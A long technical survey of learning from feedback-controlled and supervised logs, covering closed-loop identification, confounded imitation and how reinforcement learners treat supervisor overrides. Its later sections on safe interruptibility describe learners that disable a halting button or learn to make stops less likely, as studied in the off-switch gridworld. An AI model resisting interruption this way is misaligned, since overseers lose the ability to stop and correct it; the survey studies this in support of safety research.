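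The sources differ on which method is most precise. Enqvist says the direct method typically has the lowest variance if the noise model is adequate. Gevers, Ljung and Van den Hof (2000), in *Asymptotic Variance Expressions for Closed-Loop Identification*, found the same variance for the direct method and several indirect ones, including the two-stage method. Their result applies in the limit as both the number of data points and the model's complexity grow, and they note that this limit tends to hide differences between methods. For small models and ordinary amounts of data, Enqvist's ranking is safer to rely on.

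The variance formula also shows that when the analyst has to estimate both the world response and the noise, only the part of the input that comes from r reduces the variance of the estimated response. A supervisor who steers harder against gusts makes u vary more but doesn't make b easier to estimate.

### Checking the residuals

Residuals, the differences between outcomes and a model's predictions, can show that feedback is present. In closed loop, a gust that the model did not predict pushes the vehicle off course and the supervisor then steers against it, so residuals will correlate with later actions. They would not correlate if there were no feedback and the actions were independent of the disturbances.

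The example with lasting gusts shows how to interpret this sign. The table compares the correct model with one that omits the noise structure.

| Correlation of the residual with | Correct model | Model without the noise structure |
|---|---|---|
| The action that follows it | −0.65 | −0.70 |
| The action two steps before the outcome | 0 | −0.09 |
| The previous residual | 0 | 0.22 |

A strong correlation between the residuals and the next action indicates that spectral analysis, simple regression and other methods designed for open-loop data may be biased. It is not evidence against the model, because even the correct model's residuals show it. The simpler model's errors appear in the other two rows. Both correlations would be easy to distinguish from chance in a log of 10,000 steps, where chance alone would rarely produce correlations above about 0.02.

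The test works only if the log's time steps are shorter than the supervisor's reaction time. In the one-row example, where r and v are independent from row to row, the residuals of the biased regression are uncorrelated with the steering in any row, because least squares removes any correlation within a row and there is none between rows. But those residuals do correlate with r. The correlation is 0.71 at σr² = 1, while for the true b it would be zero. A log that includes the nudges therefore allows a check that the steering and position columns alone do not.

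Gustavsson and colleagues treat detecting feedback as a separate research problem. For a supervised learner, recording takeovers and reaction times is easier than inferring them later from residuals.

### The thermostat that works too well

Suppose a heater warms a room by 2°C for every kilowatt. Without heating, the room would settle at 4°C on cold nights and 12°C on mild ones. A perfect thermostat holds it at 20°C, using 8 kilowatts on cold nights and 4 on mild ones. The logged temperature is therefore constant even though the heating varies. A regression of temperature on heating has a slope of zero, so a learner might conclude that the heater has no effect. But switching it off on a cold night would lower the temperature by 16°C.

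This is the limit of the −1/K result for very large K. With weaker control, rooms would be slightly colder when heating is higher, because the heater runs most in the coldest weather. As control improves, the misleading negative slope shrinks to zero, but it never approaches 2.

Recording the weather is not enough, because the thermostat sets the heating as an exact function of the weather and a regression on both cannot separate their effects. Suppose that on half of the nights, chosen by coin toss, someone raises the setting to 21°C. On those nights the heater uses 0.5 kilowatts more on average for the same weather, and the room is 1°C warmer. The setting is a valid instrument, and dividing 1°C by 0.5 kilowatts gives the correct effect of 2°C per kilowatt. Ordinary regression of temperature on heating over the same nights gives about 0.03°C per kilowatt. If the log also includes the weather,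 regression on both heating and weather now gives the correct effect too.

The same mistake is possible with a safety driver who corrects every drift before it matters. The log would show no relation between how much the driver steered and how far the vehicle strayed, so someone analyzing it might conclude that the driver was unnecessary.

Good control also makes valid estimates less precise. Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024), in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, studied direct, indirect and joint estimates calculated separately at each frequency. For a given probing signal, all three are poor at the frequencies where control works best. Each estimate is a ratio whose denominator is small at those frequencies, and noise can bring the denominator so close to zero that the estimate's variance in a finite sample may be infinite. Taking the geometric mean over two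 or more experiments generally makes the variance finite.

Under the one-row equations, with nudges and gusts of equal size, a standard error of 0.05 requires about 900 rows when K = 1, 14,400 when K = 10 and more than a million when K = 100. The number rises with K because the supervisor treats each nudge as another disturbance and steers against it. Changing the target avoids this problem. If the driver aims for a point one unit to the left, strong control helps the vehicle get there. With K = 100 and target changes as large as the gusts, about 100 rows would be enough.

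### Instruments for unstable systems and several inputs

*Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (Al-Tawaha, Jin and Aljanaideh, 2026) extends these methods to linear systems that may be unstable without control, using the injected signal as an instrument. The method uses data from a single closed-loop run, and the controller may be unknown and even nonlinear, as long as it acts only on past outputs.

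In an unstable system, the effect of an action grows with time, so a model made up of responses to past actions would need ever larger coefficients for older actions. Al-Tawaha and colleagues add terms for actions taken after the output. The unstable part of the system decays when run backwards in time, so all the coefficients stay bounded. This works only if the closed loop is stable, since otherwise the state would grow without limit.

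Al-Tawaha and colleagues' argument for the instrument relies on timing. Each injected signal changes its own action at once, and the controller can respond to it only in later actions. The matrix that links injected signals to actions is therefore triangular, with fixed nonzero entries on its diagonal, so it is always invertible. The matrix may still be nearly non-invertible, which is the matrix version of a weak instrument. They prove that if the instrument is strong enough and the data meet regularity conditions, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, apart from a small error from using finitely many coefficients.

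In a simulated system with seven states, three of them unstable, the paper's method had the smallest error at all four noise levels tested, although the two rival methods received the correct number of states in advance. Across eight controllers that all stabilized the same smaller system, a measure of how strongly feedback recirculates the injected signal ranged from about 6 to 1,258. A controller can thus stabilize a system and still make the instrument weak, so how well a supervisor keeps the system stable is little help in predicting how much data identification will need.

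Removing the bias doesn't always improve the estimate. Narayan, Jakobsen and Uhlen (2026), in *Estimating Closed-Loop Multiple-Input Single-Output Dynamic Systems using Gaussian Processes*, applied the two-stage idea to a simulated power system with a generator and an inverter. They replaced the measured inputs with the part that current and past external signals could predict, and compared estimates with and without this replacement 100 times at each of five noise levels. The replacement improved estimates of the generator's effect on the grid frequency, but the benefit shrank as noise fell. For the inverter's effect, it made the median estimate slightly worse at every noise level, probably because the predicted inputs have their own errors, which can outweigh a small feedback bias. Narayan and colleagues recommend deciding separately for each input whether to replace it.

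### What remains in nonlinear systems

Noise averages out in a linear loop because it adds to the response to the input r without changing that response, but in a nonlinear loop it can change the response itself. Suppose that a closed loop turns r into r³, and that noise shifts the input up or down by 0.1 with equal probability. The average output is then r³ + 0.03r. Collecting more data would make the estimate of this average more precise but would not remove the extra 0.03r. Halving the noise would reduce the extra term to a quarter of its size, 0.0075r.

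Meroi derives the general version of this result for an indirect method that uses neural networks. When the noise is small, the remaining bias is proportional to the square of the noise's size and depends on how sharply the system and the controller curve. In the direct method, the noise and the recorded actions are correlated at first order. The indirect method reduces the bias without eliminating it, and Meroi claims convergence to the true system only in the linear case. The approximation also requires the effects of the noise to stay small after passing through the controller, which a high signal-to-noise ratio alone does not guarantee.

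The reduction in bias can still be large. Meroi simulated a robot whose position sensor had noise that persisted from step to step, and scored each model by how well it predicted noise-free motion without the controller. A score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average position. As the noise level rose from 0.1 to 2, the direct version's score fell from 82.9 to −7.0, while the indirect version's fell from 86.7 to 60.9. The direct version's prediction errors also had a 0.28 correlation with the measurement noise, evidence that the model had fitted some of the noise as if it were part of the robot's behavior.

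On a separate system that was unstable without control, both direct methods in the comparison produced stable models in all 40 training runs. The indirect method reproduced the instability, but it contains an exact copy of the controller that collected the data. To use it with a human supervisor, engineers would first have to estimate the supervisor's corrective policy, and errors in that estimate would carry over into the model of the world.

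## Recording who acted when training predictive models

Developers train many AI systems to predict logs of behavior. The people in those logs, like the driver who saw the trees bending, may have known things that the logs omit. A sequence model predicts each action or observation in a log from the items before it, and a world model predicts what follows an action. Both can go wrong when the log mixes the learner's own actions with those of a supervisor who knew more.

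### The two-box problem

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a frog is in the other. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, a the box that someone opens, and o what they find. An expert who knows θ always opens box θ. A model learns from a long log of the expert's choices and results, but the log does not include θ.

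The model predicts the expert well. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 before the expert opens one. After the expert opens box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty and is always right.

Now let the model choose. It picks a box at random, as its prediction of the expert suggests, and happens to pick box 1. If it updates as before, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, and it would have been just as certain about box 2. The true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. It comes from one factor in Bayes' rule:

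Action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that the expert chooses a when the hidden fact is θ. Before the box is opened there is no o, so the last factor drops out. For a = 1, the first line gives box 1 a weight of 1/2 × 1 and box 2 a weight of 1/2 × 0, so the model is certain that the prize is in box 1. The second line leaves both at 1/2, so the predicted chance of a prize is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2. Including P(a | θ) is correct only when the expert chose, because the expert's choice depended on θ and the model's did not.

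Opening the box soon exposes this mistake, but feedback in longer tasks may be too weak to expose it. Ortega and colleagues also simulate a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the learner tries arm 3 and wins nothing. This failure should divide the odds that arm 3 is the best, rather than any other given arm, by 3. A learner that treats its own pull as the expert's also multiplies those odds by 6, because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best. The failure therefore doubles the odds. The learner's probability for arm 3 rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to about 8%.

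In one of three sample runs, a learner of this kind pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although arm 1 was the best and only five rounds paid out. Another run settled mostly on arm 2, and the third happened to settle on arm 1. When the learner left out the extra factor, all three runs moved to arm 1, which received 14 of the 15 pulls across the last five rounds of each run.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) ran a similar problem for 2,000 steps under many settings, with noisy feedback on whether each pull was correct. The learner that left out the factor matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The learner that included it succeeded in some settings and failed in others, with sharp boundaries between them.

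A small change in how often feedback is wrong can affect whether a learner leaves a wrong arm. Suppose a learner always pulls the arm it rates most likely to be right, and the expert is right 60% of the time. Each pull of a wrong arm multiplies that arm's odds by 6. If the feedback is wrong 9% of the time, it offsets this increase on average, and the learner eventually leaves the arm. If the feedback is wrong 11% of the time, it doesn't fully offset the increase, and the learner tends to stay.

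### Factual and counterfactual signals

Developers seldom write such posteriors by hand, so a neural network has to learn the right one in training. Ortega and colleagues propose two training signals for this. At the start of each episode, the developers draw θ and show it only to the expert.

When an observation is due, the learner predicts it and then receives the actual observation. The loss is −log of the probability the learner gave to that observation. This signal is factual. When an action is due, the learner predicts what the expert would do, samples its own action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert then names the action they would have taken, and the loss is −log of the probability the learner gave to that action. This signal is counterfactual because the expert's action is never carried out.

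In the two-box problem, the learner finds the prize half the time when it chooses for itself, so it learns from the factual signal to expect a success rate of one half. On the slot machine, the expert mostly names the best arm regardless of which arm the learner has just pulled, so the learner gains nothing by predicting a repeat of its last pull.

The method needs an expert who knows θ and is available during training; a fixed log is not enough. If the learner draws box 2 in an episode where the expert opened box 1, the log does not show what would have happened next. Switching to an episode where the expert opened box 2 does not solve this, because the prize was in box 2 in every such episode. Ortega and colleagues point out that a larger log would not help, and that progress requires assumptions about the hidden fact.

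### What a correction reveals, and what its absence reveals

A supervised record contains some actions chosen by the supervisor and others chosen by the learner. The factor P(a | θ) belongs in the calculation only at steps where the supervisor chose the action. The supervisor's decision to step in or stay out is also evidence, because it may depend on θ.

Suppose a learner proposes boxes at random, and a supervisor who knows which box holds the prize overrides 80% of the wrong proposals and none of the right ones.

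| Situation | Chance that the executed action finds the prize |
|---|---|
| The supervisor overrode the proposal | 100% |
| The supervisor watched and let the proposal stand | 83% |
| Nobody was watching | 50% |

The middle figure is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, because the supervisor lets 60% of proposals stand, and these consist of the half that are right and another tenth that are wrong. In a log of executed actions and results from the supervised period, 90% of steps would end in a prize. A learner trained on that log would predict the same success rate after the supervisor left, but would get 50%. Selecting only the steps where the learner acted gives 83%, which is still far too high because the supervisor has removed most of the failures. The correct figure has to come from comparable periods when nobody could intervene, or from a model of the takeover rule.

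Training methods often assume that a supervisor who does not intervene finds the system's action acceptable. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, for example, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) train a robot's correction module while an operator supervises, and treat any action the operator does not correct as acceptable. This assumption is more reliable when the operator watches closely.

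### What to log

The log needs both the proposed action and the executed one. The proposed action shows what the supervisor accepted or rejected, and without it nobody can estimate the takeover rule. Storing the probability with which the learner chose its action is also useful. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2026) do this in *IADD-TR* for a system that learns from its own past behavior. They describe a car that accelerates near its starting point and brakes near its destination, so a model may associate braking with being further along the road. Their log includes position, so more varied driving would correct the mistake, and the stored probabilities show which actions the car rarely tried in a given place.

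A third column should record who acted and whether a supervisor was watching. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) uses such a marker to separate a learner's own trials from episodes in which it watched someone better informed. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating the same action as two different symbols, depending on whether the model or someone else produced it. This requires more data, because three binary items can form 8 histories, but 64 once each item can come from either source.

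The log should also contain what the supervisor could see. In an example from Gasse and colleagues, a light is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens a door when the light is red, and button B when it is green. A color-blind learner watches someone who can see the light, and the door opens whichever button that person presses. The log therefore suggests that both buttons always work, while a color-blind learner would succeed 60% of the time with A and 40% with B. If the person reports the color before each press, the learner can average over the colors:

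P(open | do(A)) = 0.6 · P(open | red, A) + 0.4 · P(open | green, A)

The last term requires cases where the person pressed A on green. A supervisor who always presses the right button never does this, so the effect of A can remain undetermined even if the supervisor reports everything. Gasse and colleagues require that the person sometimes press each button under each color.

Even without the color, the watched episodes narrow the possibilities. In 60% of them, the person pressed A and the door opened. A would have opened the door in those episodes whoever pressed it, so its true success rate is at least 60%. Gasse and colleagues' method fits one model with a hidden variable to both kinds of episode, and allows actions to depend on that variable only when the better-informed person acted. They prove that with unlimited data the method correctly learns how the world responds to actions and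 has better guarantees than using the learner's own trials alone, but their experiments cover only toy problems.

Some logged columns should not be inputs to the model. Guo and colleagues' module adds an adjustment to the action that a fixed robot policy proposes, and its training target is the operator's action minus the proposed one. If the module also receives the proposed action as an input, it can cancel that action by outputting its negative, and it then has to learn the operator's entire behavior from a small number of takeovers. In a simulated test in which a robot placed a thermal pad, the fixed policy succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding the module without that input raised success to 95%, but including the input lowered it to 40%.

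Guo and colleagues prove that the module's task with this input is mathematically equivalent to imitating the operator from scratch. The proof alone does not imply worse performance, since imitation from scratch can work with enough data. They attribute the drop in performance to the module's small size and the few corrections it was trained on.

### Why imitators repeat past actions

Systems that imitate human drivers often repeat their last action, such as continuing to brake once they have started. Researchers agree that this happens but have disagreed about why.

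*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the causal account, using the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recorded driving, the light predicts braking very well, because a driver who is braking now will usually be braking a moment later. An imitator trained with the dashboard in view learns to brake when the light is on, while one trained with only the road in view learns to brake for pedestrians. On this account, extra information can improve predictions on recorded data but make driving worse. As evidence, the paper cites an experiment by other researchers in a realistic driving game. A system with access to the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

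Their remedy is to find out which inputs influence the expert. They train one network to act on any subset of the inputs. To choose a subset, they either ask the expert about states where the resulting policies disagree or run the policies and compare their rewards. On two control tasks, comparing rewards found the right inputs within tens of episodes. On Atari games, comparing rewards worked but asking the expert did not.

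In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) reply that these experiments contain no confounder, since the previous state and action are both in the record. With unlimited data covering every situation and a flexible enough model, plain imitation would recover the expert's policy. They blame covariate shift, in which the learner meets different states from those in its training data. A small error changes the next input, which makes another error more likely. If the learner errs on one step in 10,000 under the expert's conditions, a run of 1,000 steps could in the worst case contain 100 errors, instead of the 0.1 expected without this feedback.

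More demonstrations should therefore fix the problem if Spencer and colleagues are right and the model is flexible enough, but not if the expert relied on something hidden from the model. The results from de Haan and colleagues do not settle which explanation is correct. When they added the previous action to the inputs, imitators either needed many more demonstrations or failed at every data size tested. Spencer and colleagues found that plain imitation did very well on standard benchmarks, but they consider those benchmarks too easy to show the problem.

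The two accounts largely agree when a relevant fact is hidden from the learner. Spencer and colleagues accept that an unrecorded confounder would cause poor performance even with unlimited data. Swamy and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, trace the learner's repeated actions to the extra factor in Bayes' rule. The learner treats its own first action, which may be random, as evidence of what the expert knew, and so repeats it. Which remedy is appropriate depends on what is missing from the record.

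| What the record lacks | Do more demonstrations of the same kind help? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the model can represent the expert's policy | Yes | Collect more data |
| Nothing, but the model is too limited, and the expert visits every state that the learner reaches | Not enough | Use a simulator to give more weight to the states that the learner reaches |
| States that the learner reaches after a mistake | No | Ask the expert what to do in those states |
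| A fact that the expert used | No | Record the fact, or let the learner act and ask the expert what they would have done |

DAgger, the best-known way to ask the expert, lets the learner act and collects the expert's preferred action in each state the learner reaches. It was designed to correct covariate shift, but the procedure closely resembles Ortega and colleagues' counterfactual signal. A learner that predicts the expert perfectly gains little from DAgger if no relevant fact is hidden from the learner, but if one is, the procedure remains necessary however flexible the model is.

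Other researchers try to avoid asking the expert. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats the previous action as a known source of misleading correlation and trains entirely from recorded data. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the starting state to identify misleading inputs, which they hide from the learner. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this never hides an input that influences the expert. Neither approach adds information missing from the record. Swamy and colleagues argue that strong guarantees against repetition require interaction with the environment, so success offline in a simulator may not carry over to real tasks.

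### When expert data cannot determine what to do

Expert data can be useless if it omits a fact the expert acted on, even if the learner will be able to observe that fact later. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies this case. Suppose an expert sent a delivery robot down the left corridor on 70% of runs and the right on 30%, depending on whether the floor was wet. The log omits the floor's condition. The new robot has a moisture sensor, but receives no reward from which to learn which choices are good.

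Perhaps 70% of the logged runs were dry, and the expert went left on dry floors and right on wet ones. Or perhaps 70% were wet, and the expert followed the opposite rule. Both accounts produce identical logs, but a robot that adopts the wrong one will choose the wrong corridor on every run. Knowing that 70% of the logged runs were dry would rule out the second account. If exactly half had been dry, an expert following either rule would have gone left on half of all runs, and it would be impossible to tell from the log which rule the expert had used.

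Tennenholtz and colleagues prove the general result under three conditions: the hidden fact does not affect how the state changes, its frequency may differ between the log and the new environment, and it has at least as many possible values as there are actions. Two expert policies then fit the log equally well, and each could be the best or the worst possible, depending on the unknown reward. The problem becomes solvable if the reward does not depend on the hidden fact, or if the learner can observe its reward and the log covers every value of the hidden fact that the learner will meet. In the second case, the expert data can speed up learning but does not determine which policy is best.

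### Observational and interventional world models

World models have the same problem. Gasse and colleagues describe human drivers who brake for pedestrians before the pedestrians enter the car camera's narrower field of view. In the log, pedestrians appear in front of the car after it brakes. A model trained on that log could predict it accurately, yet a planner using the model could avoid braking altogether as a way to avoid pedestrians.

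Yu (2026) points out in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* that a model that predicts outcomes from actions does not necessarily capture what the actions cause. In one of Yu's examples, a demonstrator sees the result Z of a fair coin flip and chooses action A = Z. The outcome is Y = A in the first world, where the action causes it, and Y = Z in the second, where the action has no effect. In the logs from both worlds, A and Y are always equal, and both are 1 half the time. But setting A to 1 makes Y equal 1 with certainty in the first world and with probability 1/2 in the second.

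The predictor P(Y | H, A), which predicts outcome Y from recorded history H and action A, gives the effects of actions if three conditions hold. First, the recorded outcome is the one that the action would produce if someone set it. Second, given H, the choice of action is independent of what each action would lead to. Third, every action under consideration has a positive probability in the data. A learner that chooses actions based only on H meets the second condition, as long as nobody can override it. If it also tries every action, it meets the third.

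Yu applies this to robots with world-action models, which predict a future and then choose an action associated with it. Yu proves that, with unlimited demonstrations and exact training, such a model chooses actions with the same probabilities as plain imitation. Predicting the future may still help in practice, for example by letting the model learn from video. But to improve on the demonstrator, a system has to predict what each candidate action would cause and compare the results.

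Another of Yu's examples quantifies the loss that missing information can cause. The demonstrator always takes action 0, which is worth 1/2. Action 1 is worth 1 in one world and 0 in the other. A learner that takes action 1 with probability p falls short of the best choice by (1 − p)/2 in the first world and p/2 in the second. Its worst-case loss is smallest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. An imitator, with p = 0, has a worst-case loss of 1/2. Trying action 1 once would reveal which world the learner is in and reduce its later loss to zero, although this calculation leaves out any loss from the trial itself.

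### When the problem disappears

If someone writes the right box's number on the table, the learner can read θ as the expert did. Its own action then adds nothing to what it knows about θ, and P(o | θ, a) = P(o | θ, do(a)). Ortega and colleagues expect many domains to come close to this, because rich observations often reveal the task. The problem also doesn't arise if the supervisor never had extra information. Gasse and colleagues give the example of people playing Atari games, who presumably know nothing about the machine's internal state beyond what they see and hear.

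Swamy and colleagues prove that when the hidden fact emerges gradually, a learner can match the expert's average performance over a long enough run if it trains on the results of its own actions and can recover from early mistakes. They tested this on a simulated running robot. The expert knew the target speed, while the learner could see only whether the robot was too slow or too fast. The last five steps contain information about the target, but giving them to a plain imitator made it perform worse. A learner trained with DAgger did not decline sharply when given the same history.

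Language models face a version of the problem because they predict each word partly from words they wrote themselves. The hidden fact may be what the user intends or already knows. Ortega and colleagues argue that the error is small when the user's words make that fact clear, but can be large when they are ambiguous. If developers later add the model's text to its training data as though a person had written it, retraining will reinforce the model's mistakes.

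## Choosing how a value-learning system treats overridden actions

Systems that learn from reward estimate how much reward each action leads to, then favor the actions with the highest estimates. Whether an override affects these estimates depends on the learning rule. With the same log, a system can learn to act as if nobody will ever override it under one rule, and to anticipate overrides when choosing actions under another.

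### Where an override enters an update

Let Q(s, a) be the learner's estimate of the total reward that follows if it takes action a in state s. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ per step. After each step, the software moves one estimate part of the way toward a target:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·target

target = R + γ·(value of the next state)

Here R is the reward just received and α is the learning rate. The supervisor can affect this update through the choice of a and through the value of the next state. If a robot proposed "drive on" and the supervisor stopped it, the software could update the estimate for either driving on or stopping. The value of the next state depends on which action the software assumes will come next.

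Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, define a model for this situation called the modified-action Markov decision process. The standard model of reinforcement learning consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probability that each action leads to each next state. They add P(a | π, s), the probability that a is the executed action in state s when the learner's policy is π. Without a supervisor, this equals π(a | s).

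The added component can depend on the whole policy, so the model covers a supervisor who inspects a neural network before letting it run. But the component can't depend on earlier states. Human takeovers tend to follow stalled progress, so they fit the model only if the state includes recent history. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a paper on drones, nonetheless describes this line of research as the closest formal abstraction of the interruptions it studies.

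Langlois and Everitt compare three learning rules. All three update the estimate for the executed action, but they differ in which next action a′ they use to value the next state s′.

| Rule | Target | Next action a′ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | R + γ·max Q(s′, a′) | The one with the highest estimate |
| Virtual Sarsa | R + γ·Q(s′, a′) | A draw from the learner's own policy |
| Empirical Sarsa | R + γ·Q(s′, a′) | The one executed, after any override |

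Suppose a delivery robot drives down a corridor, earns a reward of 1 and reaches a junction. There, it currently estimates the value of driving on at 10, waiting at 6 and stopping at 0, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. Its policy proposes driving on 80% of the time and waiting 20% of the time, but a supervisor stops it on half of all visits, whatever it proposes. On this visit it proposes to wait, and the supervisor stops it.

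| Rule | Target on this visit | Average target |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 10 |
| Virtual Sarsa | 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 | 9.28 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 5.14 |

If the robot stops exploring and always proposes to drive on, virtual Sarsa's average rises to 10, the same as Q-learning's. Empirical Sarsa's rises only to 5.5 because the supervisor still stops half the visits. The supervisor's presence at the end of the corridor therefore lowers the value that empirical Sarsa learns for it.

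Empirical Sarsa accounts for the supervisor only at later steps. At the junction, the robot compares 10, 6 and 0 as if its choice were certain to be carried out. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward account for the supervisor at every step.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions during training do not stop it from learning what would be best without them. A supervisor sometimes interrupts the learner by replacing its policy with another. At any point, we can compare the reward the learner would collect if the interruptions ended there with the reward the best possible policy would collect from the same situation. For a safely interruptible learner, the difference shrinks to zero over time.

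The paper gives a two-state example in which a learner can fail this test. In the first state, the learner can stay for a reward of 0.9 per step or move to the second state for a reward of 1. In the second state, it earns 1 per step unless a supervisor forces an action with no reward. With γ = 0.5, moving is worth 2 without interruptions and staying is worth 1.8. Once interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. Ordinary Sarsa updates its values using the executed actions, so it learns to stay. If the supervisor then left for good, staying would be worth 0.2 less than moving.

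Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under suitable conditions and that Sarsa is not. They make Sarsa safely interruptible by drawing the next action from the learner's own policy, a rule that Langlois and Everitt call virtual Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt extend the result from interruptions to any modification their model covers.

A system can be safely interruptible in this sense and still be hard to stop, because a learning rule that leaves stops out of its values does not make the stop button reliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "interruptibility" for the practical property that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with the mechanism. A learner with a reliable stop button can still change its behavior to make stops less likely.

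### Every action must still occur

The guarantees hold for learners that keep a separate estimate for each state and action, when rewards are bounded and learning rates shrink at a suitable speed. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning then converges to the values that would be correct without the supervisor, if every action continues to occur in every state. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values if its policy also settles on the actions with the highest estimates.

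Empirical Sarsa also requires that some policy be consistent with the values it produces. Langlois and Everitt give an example where no policy is. Action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns the learner to the same choice, but if the policy is certain to choose action 3, the supervisor substitutes action 2. With γ = 0.9, a learner that always chooses action 1 values action 3 at 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and should switch to it. Once it always chooses action 3, that action is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and it should switch back. Mixing actions 1 and 3 doesn't help, because action 3 is then always worth more than action 1.

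Under all three rules, a strict supervisor can violate the requirement that every action keeps occurring. Learners usually explore by choosing a random action some of the time, but the supervisor can override that choice too. If the supervisor always blocks an action, the learner's estimate of that action's value never changes. If that estimate starts high, the learner may keep proposing the action indefinitely.

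Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to let some interruptions fail. In one version, on the nth visit to a state, the learner explores with probability 1/√n and ignores an interruption with the same probability. If there are two available actions and the supervisor always tries to block one of them, the blocked action is taken with probability 1/(2n). Over unlimited visits it is taken infinitely often, as the theorem requires, but in the first million visits it is taken only about seven times on average.

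This schedule is hard to reconcile with the Singapore Consensus's requirement that operators can stop an agent at any point. If the blocked action would injure someone, even seven occurrences are too many. Developers then have to learn the action's value in a simulator or accept that it remains unknown.

### Off switches and whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents two small test environments that show both the drawback and the benefit of ignoring overrides. In both, the learner moves around a grid, loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching a goal.

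In the off-switch environment, the way to the goal passes through a square where a supervisor halts the learner half the time. A halted run lasts until step 100 and scores about −100. The learner can take a longer route to press a button that disables the halting mechanism. The designers want the learner not to press the button.

In the whisky environment, a flask on the direct path gives 5 extra points, but after drinking from it the learner moves at random 90% of the time and struggles to reach the goal. Here the designers want the learner to foresee this and walk around the flask.

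Langlois and Everitt ran the three rules on slightly modified versions of both environments.

| Rule | Leaves the off switch working? | Avoids the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes |

No rule passed both tests. The learning rule treats a supervisor's halt and a drunken stumble as the same kind of event, because in both the executed action differs from the one the policy selected. A rule that estimates future value as if the policy's selected actions will be executed ignores both. Virtual Sarsa's result on the off switch was less stable than it appears in the table, because individual runs switched between strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate they used in that environment.

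### Is off-policy learning enough?

Off-policy methods such as Q-learning learn about one policy while another chooses the actions. On-policy methods such as Sarsa learn about the policy that they follow. Methods of both kinds can learn values that leave out the supervisor's overrides. Leike and colleagues found that Rainbow, a neural-network version of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, while an on-policy method learned to press the button. However, virtual Sarsa also ignores overrides, although it is on-policy.

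An off-policy algorithm does not necessarily ignore interruptions either. Rainbow did so only after Leike and colleagues changed the code to update the estimate for the executed action. At the robot's junction, suppose the software uses Q-learning, and the supervisor stops half of all attempts to drive on but never interferes with waiting. If the software updates the estimate for the executed action, the estimate for driving on stays at 10. If it updates the estimate for the proposed action instead, the estimate for driving on falls to (10 + 0)/2 = 5, and the robot learns to wait, which is worth 6.

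Many systems speed up learning by adding up the rewards from several steps before turning to an estimate, but this can let the supervisor's overrides affect the learned values. Suppose each uninterrupted step earns 1 and every state is worth 10, with γ = 0.9. The one-step target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the supervisor takes over for the second and third steps and they earn nothing, the three-step target is 1 + 0 + 0 + 0.729 × 10 = 8.29. Leike and colleagues used one-step targets for this reason, after finding that Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky when it used three steps. That was the right behavior in that environment, but it shows that changes to the system's actions were affecting what it learned.

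The guarantee also fails when several learners share an environment and each sees only its own actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with two Q-learners that each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward if they match. Suppose the second learner currently favors 1 but picks at random on 10% of steps. The first learner then earns a reward 5% of the time when it chooses 0. If a supervisor forces the second learner to choose 1 90% of the time, this falls to 0.5%. The first learner's values therefore depend on how often the second is interrupted.

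El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by telling every learner when any of them has been interrupted and deleting the interrupted steps. Orseau and Armstrong's warning about deletion does not apply in this model, because the decision to interrupt depends on the state and the chosen actions, not on what happens next. Deletion would be unsafe if a safety driver took over only once a skid had begun. If 20% of fast turns end in a skid and the software deletes all of those turns, the remaining log will contain no fast turns that end in a skid.

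The convergence proofs assume a separate estimate for each state and action, so they don't cover neural networks. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the learner into.

### Deciding what belongs to the world

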